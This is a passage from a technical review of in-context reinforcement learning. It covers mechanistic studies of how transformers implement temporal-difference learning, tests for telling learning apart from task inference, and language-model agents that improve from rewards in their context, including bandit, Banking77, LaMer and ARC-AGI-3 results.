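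Other groups have used random matrices in the same way. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) noted that most earlier work had shown adaptation only within a small range of similar tasks, and used random matrices to convert tasks with different numbers of sensors and controls to a common format. *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds each matrix as the product of a random sequence of base matrices. Sequences that begin the same way form branches of a tree, which gives the training tasks a hierarchy that independent random matrices lack.

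Wang and colleagues trained OmniRL only on randomly generated decision problems, rather than disguising existing tasks as these methods do. It then adapted to the frozen lake and Dark Room tasks described earlier, as well as a cliff-walking task, a pendulum task and games with several agents. None of these looks like its training tasks, but the generator can in theory produce any problem with a finite set of states and actions, so a frozen lake may be an unusual member of the very wide family OmniRL trained on. On this reading, OmniRL is still inferring the task, but the family is so wide that the distinction between task inference and learning matters less in practice.

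Agents trained on narrower collections have done worse, including Vintix on new manipulation tasks and the cooking agents that Jing and colleagues paired with unfamiliar kinds of partner. On present evidence, transfer to a new kind of task is possible but depends heavily on how the designers generated the training tasks.

There may also be a limit that more varied training cannot remove. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a LessWrong post, argues that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate what another learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. In the discussion, its author proposes training a language model only on material from before linear algebra existed, putting linear algebra textbooks in its context, and asking it to go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices,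 and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up such a chain of concepts each time it produces a word.

A commenter replies that the model could write explanations for itself and read them back, which would remove the limit on the number of steps. The author answers that a model with fixed weights would have as much trouble understanding these notes as the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment. The author's argument does not apply to Dark Room or bandits, where the agent has no new concepts to learn, but it explains why success on them may not extend to tasks where each discovery depends on earlier ones.

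### A checklist for testers

No single behavioural test distinguishes between learning, task inference and recall, so a convincing evaluation has to combine several. Each row in this table assumes that the weights stay fixed and the agent passes the test.

| Test | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare returns with the memory kept and the memory wiped between episodes | A fixed policy that ignores earlier episodes | All three explanations |
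| Move the reward and swap the context to match | Replaying one route regardless of the evidence | A store of routes, or "return to the rewarded cell" |
| Use new combinations of familiar parts, as in Dark Key-to-Door | Looking up complete solutions | Inference about each part, or a simple rule |
| Reverse which options are usually best, as in the odd-and-even bandit | A fixed preference learned in training | Task inference that still considers rare cases |
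| Start from a weak demonstration | Plain copying | Any rule that finds a shorter way to the same reward |
| Plot individual runs as well as averages, and look for gradual gains | A single jump after the first success | Imitation of the source's gradual pace |
| Sort or replace rewards without changing the totals | Sensitivity to order or irrelevant detail in those contexts | Any method based on tallies, Bayesian or not |
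| Average over the model's own imagined continuations | Predictable drift in its beliefs from that context | Violations in other contexts, and poor decisions |
| Scramble the observations and controls in new ways | Stored routes and fixed meanings for actions | Inference within the family of scrambled tasks |
| Change the goals, the physics and the controls together | Inference limited to the original family, and rules specific to it | A wider family, or a simple rule that works on both kinds of task |

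## What the network computes when it adapts

Behavioural tests compare a network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also examine the weights and the numbers that pass between layers as the network reads its record. Some choose weights by hand to prove that a transformer could run a known learning algorithm, while others analyse trained networks to find out what they compute. Much of this work starts from temporal-difference learning.

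### Passing value back from the reward

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value $V$ of each state, which is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there on. After every step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\left[\,r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\,\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the TD error, which prioritised level replay also uses to rank tasks.

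Suppose a task leads from state A to state B and then ends, and only the step out of B earns a reward, which is 1. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ 0.9, and start both values at 0. In the first episode, the step from A earns no reward and B's value is still 0, so A stays at 0. The step out of B has an error of 1, which raises B to 0.5. In the second episode, B's value is now 0.5, so the step from A has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises A to 0.225. Over many episodes, B approaches 1 and A approaches 0.9.

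### One layer of attention, one update

An ordinary TD agent keeps its estimates in a table or in its weights, but an agent with fixed weights has to keep them in the numbers it computes while reading its context. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can do this in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, so the match scores weight the sum directly and can be negative.

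Each past step enters the network as a column with three parts: a description $\phi_j$ of the state, the discounted description $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ of the next state, and the reward. One more column describes the state to be valued and has a 0 in its reward slot. The chosen weights leave the descriptions alone and change only the reward slots. For the slot $y_i$ of past step $i$, a layer computes

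$$y_i\leftarrow y_i+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}y_j\;\phi_j\cdot(\gamma\phi_{i+1}-\phi_i)$$

where the sum covers all $n$ recorded steps. At the start, each slot holds a reward, which is also the TD error when every value is 0. After each layer, the slot holds the TD error that remains under the improved estimates. The slot in the extra column holds the estimated value of the state in question, with a minus sign.

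In the two-step task, let A have the description (1, 0), B (0, 1) and the end (0, 0). The record contains one episode, so $n=2$. With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives each update an effective step size of 0.5.

| | Slot for the step from A | Slot for the step from B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
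| After layer 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The ordinary TD agent reaches these values after one, two and three episodes. The network reaches them from a single recorded episode because every layer processes the same steps again.

Wang and colleagues tested a 15-layer version on 300 random tasks that differed in their states, rewards and policies. Its estimates became more accurate as the record grew, even though its weights stayed the same. However, when each state has its own separate description, as in the example, value moves back only one step per layer, so a reward 20 steps away cannot affect a 15-layer network's estimate.

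### Does training find these weights?

Although weights that implement TD provably exist, a trained network could use a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues constructed weights for three others. They then trained small linear transformers on random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. Training pushed the networks towards accurate values without specifying how to compute them. After 4,000 tasks, the weights of a three-layer network closely matched the TD construction, apart from scaling. They did not match when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task.

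Their proof covers only a single layer and shows that once the weights enter a certain set, the average training update keeps them there. They do not prove that training reaches this set, and the set also includes weights that implement a different method, residual gradient. Their network only estimates how good a fixed policy is and does not choose actions.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the approach to two algorithms that do improve a policy. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic keeps state values (the critic) and action preferences (the actor), and strengthens the preference for actions that led to a positive TD error. One layer of linear attention can carry out one update of either algorithm, taking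 the current estimates as part of its input and outputting the new ones.

Liang and Lai trained the layer to copy the updates of a teacher that runs the algorithm. They prove that training converges exponentially fast if the tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to a solution, and they describe this as the first convergence guarantee in the field. In their experiments, the relevant weights started as small random numbers and still reached the constructed pattern after training on 5,000 random problems with nine states and four actions. They then tested the transformer on 100 unseen problems, using its updates to set the policy that gathered the next batch of data. The policy's returns closely followed the teacher's and approached the best possible.

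The network did only a small part of the work, however. An outside program turned the estimates into actions, added random exploration and assembled each new input. For actor-critic, it also precomputed how each preference affects the probability of an action, and without this the transformer did not recover the exact actor update. A version with one head of ordinary softmax attention did not match the teacher. The loss directly rewarded copying the update, so the network's success is less surprising than that of Wang and colleagues' network, which learned TD without such a reward.

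*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can make more updates without more layers by using chain of thought. The model generates intermediate results and reads them back before it answers. Xie and colleagues prove that a single layer can use each generated result for one more TD update over the same record. The bound on the error falls by a constant factor per update until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record. If each update removed 10 per cent of the remaining error, 44 updates would reduce it to 1 per cent of its initial value. Doubling the length of the record would roughly halve the floor. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, so the proof is not direct evidence about written reasoning in language models.

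The three constructions have different kinds of support:

| Construction | Do suitable weights exist? | Does training find them in small models? |
|---|---|---|
| TD, one update per layer | Proved for any number of layers | Yes, in experiments with one to four layers; no proof that training gets there |
| SARSA and actor-critic, one update | Proved for one layer | Yes, in experiments; proved only for starts near a solution |
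| TD, one update per generated result | Proved for one layer | Yes, in small experiments; a proof shows only that the weights minimise the training loss in the limit of many updates |

None of these experiments tests whether large agents use such weights. The Adaptive Agent has softmax attention, takes camera images as input and was trained mainly to earn reward. A network like that could have learned a quite different computation, as even a much smaller network did.

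### Taking a maze solver apart

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studied a three-layer transformer that had learned to predict the best action from a record of exploration, like Lee and colleagues' decision-pretrained transformer. One version worked in a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden reward and another in tree-shaped mazes. The network received a list of ten random numbers for each location, and every task used new lists, so it could not recognise places from training. In the grid, one reward in the record was usually enough for near-maximum returns. If the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in more than 60 per cent of test runs, compared with 2 per cent for random choice.

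Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually fall into two groups. Model-free methods, such as TD, learn values and act on them directly. Model-based methods learn how the world responds to actions and use this to plan. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both.

Linear decoders were used to look for values in the network. These are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from the network's internal numbers and then checked on new tasks. In the grid, the decoders read the value of the current cell accurately, but they did even better when value was defined by straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves. This suggests that the network represents the layout of the grid and not value as such. In the tree mazes, the decoders could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, which is not enough to guide an agent through the rest of the maze.

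An agent that plans a route when it acts needs information about the places along the way. Fang and Rajan measured how much each recorded step influenced the decision, and found that steps near the agent and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the network's access to the in-between places when it chose an action, and it still chose correctly.

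In the grid, the network instead seems to build a map. It links neighbouring steps in the record, gives each cell a pair of coordinates, calculates the direction from the current cell to the goal and moves that way. By the second layer, the decoders could read the coordinates and the direction. Blocking access to steps near the agent or the goal impaired decisions most when done in that layer, which suggests that the network calculates the direction there.

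The tree mazes require a different method. The test maze has 127 places, and going left or right is the best move only in the six on the path from the root to the reward. The network usually moves back towards the root. While reading the record, it works backwards from the reward and marks the recorded steps on that path. To act, it looks up the steps that involve its current location and, if they are marked, takes the direction they indicate. Restricting the last layer to steps involving the current location did not change its output, but restricting it further to unmarked ones made the network's decisions worse.

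In both versions, the network stores intermediate results in its memory tokens, the internal columns that represent past steps. Wang and colleagues' construction also stores intermediate results there, in its case TD errors. Fang and Rajan conclude that their network's methods are neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. In their tests, this is clearest for planning at the moment of decision, but marking a path backwards from the reward looks a lot like planning in advance.

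These methods also depend on the family of tasks. Heading straight for the goal works in an open grid but would fail in one with walls, and moving towards the root is a good default only in a tree. The network calculates from new evidence rather than replaying stored routes, but its calculations suit the tasks it trained on. This is fairly sophisticated task inference. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five trained networks in detail. A fixed exploration policy produced all the records, so their study does not show how an agent decides where to explore.

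### Error signals in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for TD errors in a much larger network trained on text. They had Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, play a game in which it chose left or right to reach one of two states and then chose again for a reward. The actions in the first seven of the 30 episodes were random. Over 100 runs, the model did clearly better than chance and often found the best policy, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. Q-learning, a TD method, predicted the large model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated frequent actions.

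Each layer of the model represents a word or word fragment with 8,192 numbers, and a single number often helps represent many concepts. Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert these numbers into features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34 of 80. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, and it jumped when a reward or a transition was unexpected. When the researchers switched this feature off, the model received less reward and behaved less like a Q-learning agent. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the model's behaviour less like Q-learning.

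In another test, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when its context contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Switching off four features that closely tracked the TD error made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features had very little effect.

With a correlation of 0.58, the feature accounts for about a third of the variation in the TD error, and it was the best match among many candidates. A general signal of surprise would also rise and fall with the TD error in many of these situations. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when the model predicted a random walk between connected words, with no reward. They interpret this as TD learning about the structure of the graph, which may be right, but a broader prediction-error signal could also explain it. The interventions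 show that the model uses these features, but not that it carries out the whole TD update, in which the error changes a stored value as the formula requires.

### What tips training towards memorising

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) investigates why some networks learn a general procedure and others memorise their tasks. Its setting has no actions or rewards. A program creates $K$ random tables, each giving the probabilities of moving between ten symbols. It generates each training sequence from one of these tables, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next symbol.

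The network can predict the next symbol well in two ways. The first is to count which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If the current symbol has appeared four times, followed three times by symbol 3 and once by symbol 7, the network gives symbol 3 a probability of 75 per cent and symbol 7 a probability of 25 per cent. This method works for any table. The second is to identify which of the $K$ tables produced the sequence and use the copy stored in the network's weights. This method needs a shorter sequence, but it fails on new tables.

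Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each strategy. The counting circuit is an induction head. Its first attention layer copies the previous symbol into each position, and its second finds the positions where this copy matches the current symbol and averages the symbols there. The memorising circuit turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a code and averages the codes into one list of numbers, the task vector. A later layer combines the task vector with the current symbol to make a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from a sequence generated by table B while the network was reading a sequence from table A, its predictions suited table B.

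Which circuit the network ends up with depends on the number of tables and on how long it trains:

| Tables in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises the tables and never learns to count |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns to count, then gradually switches to memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | It appears to keep counting, however long it trains |

The lower threshold comes from a race between the circuits. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of tables, while memorising takes longer with more tables. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more of the training signal, which slows the other's development. With 94 tables, some training runs developed the counting circuit early and others never did. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing how fast the circuits developed. Slowing the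 counting circuit's training roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of its table raised it about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a point, and removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. A larger network may therefore need more varied tasks to avoid memorising, which fits the finding in XLand that large networks gained most from a larger task pool. The threshold of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because memorisation near the threshold is too slow to observe directly, and a second method gave about 5,000.

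Longer training can improve or harm generalisation. Between the two thresholds, a network that generalises well may lose this ability if training continues, even as its training loss improves. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear and then fade. But Kirsch's image classifiers learned their general method only after a long plateau, so stopping early does not always help. Testing on held-out tasks throughout training is safer.

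The two thresholds also reconcile earlier explanations. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attributed the switch from memorising to generalising to differences in learning speed, and Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed another explanation. According to Gibson and colleagues, the switch can look like a race between the two in some settings and a capacity limit in others.

With enough tables and a long enough task vector, the simplified memorising circuit also learned to predict sequences from new tables as well as the counting strategy does. So a network can start by identifying familiar tasks and, given enough variety, use the same kind of circuit to represent unfamiliar ones.

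### From predicting to acting

The general pattern probably applies to agents too, because storing more tasks takes more capacity whether the network predicts symbols or chooses actions. OmniRL showed a similar progression as the number of its training tasks grew. The thresholds do not apply, because they come from a tiny network and ten symbols, and a task in XLand contains far more to memorise than a ten-by-ten table.

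An agent's actions determine what enters its record, whereas a network that predicts symbols receives the same sequence whether its predictions are good or bad. An agent could have a circuit that averages past rewards perfectly and still behave like the greedy bandit player, which gives up on the better arm after one unlucky pull. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also changes the training data, so the competition between memorising and generalising could end differently than it does for predictors.

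Most of the mechanistic studies leave out the problem of exploration or solve it by hand. Wang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues evaluate fixed policies, Fang and Rajan supply the exploration record, and Liang and Lai use an outside program to add random actions. Llama chose most of its own actions in the two-step game, but only after seven random episodes and with instructions to explore early. These studies explain very little about how a network learns to seek out the experience it needs, though they explain a good deal about how it can use experience it already has.

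## Language-model agents that learn from rewards in their context

Language models can attempt an unfamiliar task without prior meta-reinforcement learning. Their developers train them to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and often train them further by reinforcement learning to follow instructions or solve problems. When such a model acts as an agent, its context is text that includes a description of the task, the model's past actions and reasoning, the results of any tools it used, and sometimes notes it wrote after an earlier attempt.

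A language model can use what it learned from text instead of exploring. If Dark Room is described in words, the model may propose a systematic sweep of the grid before its first move. If the task is to heat a potato, it will probably look for a microwave straight away. This knowledge makes language models capable agents, but it also makes their improvement harder to interpret. A model may do better on its third attempt because it learned from the rewards, because it read in the transcript what its actions did, or simply because it made three different guesses.

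### Policy iteration by prompting

Early attempts to do reinforcement learning with a language model left much of the algorithm to ordinary code. In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) used Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on program code, and kept its weights fixed. The classic method of policy iteration estimates how good each action is under the current policy, switches to a policy that picks the best action, and repeats.

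One of their six small tasks is a chain of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can move left, move right or "try goal", which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent is in state 2. For each of the three actions, an outside program prompts the model with similar past steps to predict the reward, the next state and whether the episode ends. It then prompts the model with some recent episodes to predict the agent's next action, and repeats both steps until the simulated episode ends.

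If the imagined play is competent, moving right leads to a reward on the third action, and moving left leads to a reward on the fifth. With a discount factor of 0.8, these rewards are worth $0.8^2=0.64$ and $0.8^4=0.41$, while trying at once is worth nothing. The program moves right and stores the result. As the recent episodes get better, the imagined play also gets better, which improves the estimates.

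The method found good policies on all six tasks, which none of the three alternatives did. In a shooting game with two aliens, it first learned to hit one and then to hit both. But only the largest Codex model learned consistently, and the smaller models learned nothing harder than the chain. The learning rule also came from the outside program, which selected the examples, added up the rewards and chose the action, while the model made the predictions. The program's prompts pointed out useful facts, such as whether the current state matched the goal.

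### Five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) let the model choose its actions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits described in words. In the harder one, the model has 100 presses to use on five buttons. One button gives a reward with probability 0.6, and the others each do so with probability 0.4.

The prompt varied in five ways, which gave 32 designs. For example, the prompt could include a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, or it could replace the raw list of past presses with a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. It could also let the model reason before answering.

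Total reward is a noisy measure over so few presses. Even an agent that always presses the best button will score anywhere from about 50 to 70. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also counted the runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half. In these runs, the agent is unlikely to go back to the best button, like the greedy agent that gives up on the better arm. The table gives both measures, with reward scaled so that 0 is the average for a worse button and 1 is the average for the best.

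| Agent | Runs that abandoned the best button | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.47 |

The basic prompt has the highest reward in the table. It tended to settle on one button early, which yields a high reward when that button happens to be the best one. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the runs to 500 presses, over 60 per cent of them abandoned the best button, and average reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

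Only the set-up that combined the hint, summary and reasoning led to good exploration. Some others failed by exploring too much. When GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button instead of picking one, it kept pressing all five about equally often and never used what it had found.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary was essential, which would mean that the model needed a program to do its bookkeeping. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Over 200 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about five of 40 runs (12 per cent) with the raw list and about one (3 per cent) with the summary. The models also date from 2023, so these failures are a historical baseline and weak evidence of what current models can do. The test is still useful because it detects a failure that may not be visible in a short reward curve.

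### Told only "right" or "wrong"

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks where knowledge of the world helps, unlike guessing which of five identical buttons gives the highest reward. In one of them, Banking77, the model sorts 10,000 questions from bank customers, one at a time, into 77 categories, such as "declined transfer". After each answer, the model gets automated written feedback on whether it was right, but is never shown the correct category.

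Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on separate test questions fell from 17.2 to 10.4 per cent with the full record of successes and failures in its context. Monea and colleagues then had the program discard the failures and put a random tenth of the successes in each prompt. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent. With as many correctly labelled examples as their contexts could hold, Llama reached 84.6 per cent and Qwen reached 86.2 per cent.

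The random selection helps because language models are sensitive to the wording of their prompts, so a different set of examples leads to different guesses, some of which are right. Unlike a model that learns from a teacher's examples, this one has to produce the correct answers itself before it can learn from them. The filter then reduces the record to correct examples, and the model only has to generalise from those.

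A failure carries little information here. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a wrong guess rules out only one of them, whereas a correct guess identifies the answer. That explains why failures would add little, but not why they made performance worse. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them.

### Putting scores in the prompt

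In *Reward Is Enough*, a program adds each of the model's answers and its numerical rewards to the prompt, even when the answer fails, and then asks for another attempt. In the simplest version, the program alternates between asking for an answer completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that will score higher.

One test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 plays, and a second copy, prompted to act as judge, scores each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certainly still possible). In one recorded attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player computed 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10. The judge gave the first two steps a 3 and the last a 0. The scores correctly place the mistake in the last step, where 6 × 4 would have made 24.

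Given 50 attempts per problem, this method found a correct answer to 90 per cent of 100 problems. Retrying without any record of earlier attempts reached 49 per cent, and two methods that use written feedback, Self-Refine and Reflexion, reached 47 and 44 per cent.

With plain retrying, a single attempt succeeded 6 per cent of the time. If every try at every problem had that chance, 50 tries would solve $1-0.94^{50}$, or 95 per cent, of the problems. They solved only about half, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems. Anything that makes its attempts more varied could therefore help a lot, whether or not the model learns from the rewards. *Reward Is Enough* tested this by asking only for different answers and leaving out the rewards, and performance was much worse. But that version also dropped the request to improve on earlier attempts, so it changed two things. Setting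 every reward to zero, a cleaner control, also lowered performance.

In the Game of 24, the same model is both player and judge, so its scores add no outside information. The method relies on the model being better at checking answers than producing them. In ScienceWorld, a text game of 30 science experiments, the rewards come from the game. GPT-4.1 mini's best return there averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 with Self-Refine and 75 when it retried without a record.

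In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to guess the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only the titles and a score for each guess. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while other methods levelled off. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so it probably improved by using the scores. But the scores measure how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the guess, so a longer guess can score higher without being any closer in meaning.

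On mathematics competitions, learning from scores had only a small advantage over written feedback. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7 per cent of the AIME problems using scores and 43.3 per cent using Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in 30. With reasoning on, it solved one more problem using Self-Refine than using scores.

### Training for the second attempt

Developers can also train a language model to explore. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks in which the agent has to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. Their method, PAPRIKA, has the model play each task many times, pairs the best episode with a randomly chosen worse one, and adjusts the weights to make the model's own words in the better episode more likely relative to those in the worse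 one.

Generating episodes takes more computation than updating the weights, so PAPRIKA also has to choose its tasks carefully. It ranks them by the standard deviation of the score divided by its mean. For a task that the model either wins or loses, with a probability $p$ of winning, this ratio is

$$\nu=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A task that the model wins one time in ten scores 3, and one that it wins nine times in ten scores 0.33. The ranking therefore favours tasks that the model can win but rarely does. UCB uses these scores to decide which group to draw from next.

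Tajwar and colleagues report that the trained models' skills transferred to groups of tasks left out of training. The models adapt within one episode, for example by using earlier answers to narrow down a hidden word. Their training does not reward a failed episode for helping the next one succeed.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give that credit by applying the lifetime return of RL² to a language model. Their method, LaMer, lets the model attempt the same task up to three times and stops at the first success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context. The return from the start of a lifetime is

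$$G=g_0+0.6\,g_1+0.36\,g_2$$

where $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the returns of the three attempts. Training also rewards a reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with the best of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

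| Task and training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In two of the three tasks, LaMer does worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much better by the third. The Adaptive Agent never clearly showed this trade-off, but LaMer's objective encourages it. If a success is worth 1, LaMer's average return in Minesweeper is 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60. The ordinary agent gets 0.54, though it would be ahead if only the first attempt counted.

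It is less clear that LaMer's model learns from its failures. Success within three attempts can also rise because the attempts are more varied, and Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's were more varied than the ordinary agent's. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard, an agent with a 44.1 per cent chance per attempt and no memory would solve 83 per cent within three. Boards differ in difficulty, so such an agent would solve fewer, possibly fewer than LaMer's 74.4 per cent. Running LaMer's trained model with its memory cleared after each attempt would show whether it learns from its failures.

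There is indirect evidence that the model's reflections matter. When LaMer kept only the reflections, it solved 56.4 per cent of Sokoban tasks and 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 34.8 and 69.5 per cent when it kept only the raw record. Training probably makes the reflections more useful, since Reflexion, which uses no training, did no better than plain prompting on Sokoban. This is consistent with the mixed results that Bai and colleagues had with written lessons.

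To test for transfer, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chore in the text game ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involve cooling an object and 50.2 per cent of those that involve moving two objects, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. These gains are sizeable, but the new chores are similar to the training chores. For example, cooling an object requires most of the same skills as heating one, which was a training chore. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because its attempts at a task have to run one after another.

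### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning by interaction more directly. Its games come without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, as revised in April, the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50 per cent. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

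In September the foundation published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses, the programs that pass a game's observations to the model, carry out its actions and manage its context. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent on one that includes context-management features designed by OpenAI.

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent compares models with different weights. Astra may be better at learning from a new game, but it may also have started with more knowledge of how such games tend to work. For example, if a game had a yellow tile that opened a door, a model that already expected tiles to open doors would step on it early and look like a fast learner, even though it had learned most of the answer in training.

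The gap between the two harnesses is more informative because both use the same model, so prior training alone can't explain the 37-point difference. Much of it probably reflects how well the agent retains what it has seen and worked out. However, an agent that notes "yellow tile opens door" has learned this from an observation, and might have written the same note if the game had given no reward. The scores therefore show that these agents can master unfamiliar games, but not how much of that ability comes from training, note-keeping or learning through reward.

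Two changes to the test would help separate these. A tester could plot the score of each attempt with and without clearing the agent's notes and record between attempts. The tester could also use games that break common conventions, for example by making the yellow tile lock the door, to see how quickly an agent gives up a wrong expectation.

### Taking the rewards away

To find out whether reward matters, a tester can keep the model, the tasks and the past attempts the same and change only the rewards in the context. There are three standard ways to do this:

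- Remove the rewards, so that the model sees only what it did and what happened.
- Shuffle them among the attempts. The context then contains the same numbers, but they no longer indicate which attempts were good.
- Reverse them, so that successes look like failures and failures like successes.

If the model learns from reward, its learning curve should rise when the rewards are correct, stay much flatter when they are missing or shuffled, and possibly fall when they are reversed. If it relies instead on prior knowledge, observations or varied guesses, the curve should look similar in all four cases.

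Monea and colleagues ran two of these controls on Llama 3.1 8B, using the method that puts a random tenth of past episodes in each prompt. The table shows the model's final accuracy, in per cent, on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories.

| Feedback in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Successes only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
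| Successes and failures, true feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Successes and failures, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Successes and failures, reversed feedback | 28.2 | 44.8 |

Accuracy here rose by about 14 points on both tasks without any feedback. With 500 test questions, chance accounts for only about 4 points in either direction. Monea and colleagues describe the gains without feedback as negligible, but that is true only of their simpler method. The model apparently benefits just from seeing more questions of the same kind along with its own answers.

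The fair comparison with the controls is the row that keeps both successes and failures, because in the first row with experience the program used the rewards to remove the failures before the model received anything. On Banking77, accuracy rose by 28.6 points with true feedback and by 13.6 with no feedback, so the feedback itself accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. On CLINC150 it accounts for 58 per cent. Reversed feedback did about as well as none on Banking77 and somewhat better on CLINC150, which is hard to explain if the model treats its rewards as accurate.

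Rewards mattered even less in Kwon and colleagues' more recent tests. But *Reward Is Enough* found a clear drop in performance without rewards, so how much they matter seems to depend on the task, the model and the prompt.

One reason may be how much the model can work out without feedback. Monea and colleagues also replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "label5". The model could then no longer use its knowledge of banking to choose a label, and had to learn from feedback which label went with which kind of question. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 still rose from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent, and it did not improve without rewards. The final accuracy is much lower than with real names, but the improvement is stronger evidence of learning from reward.

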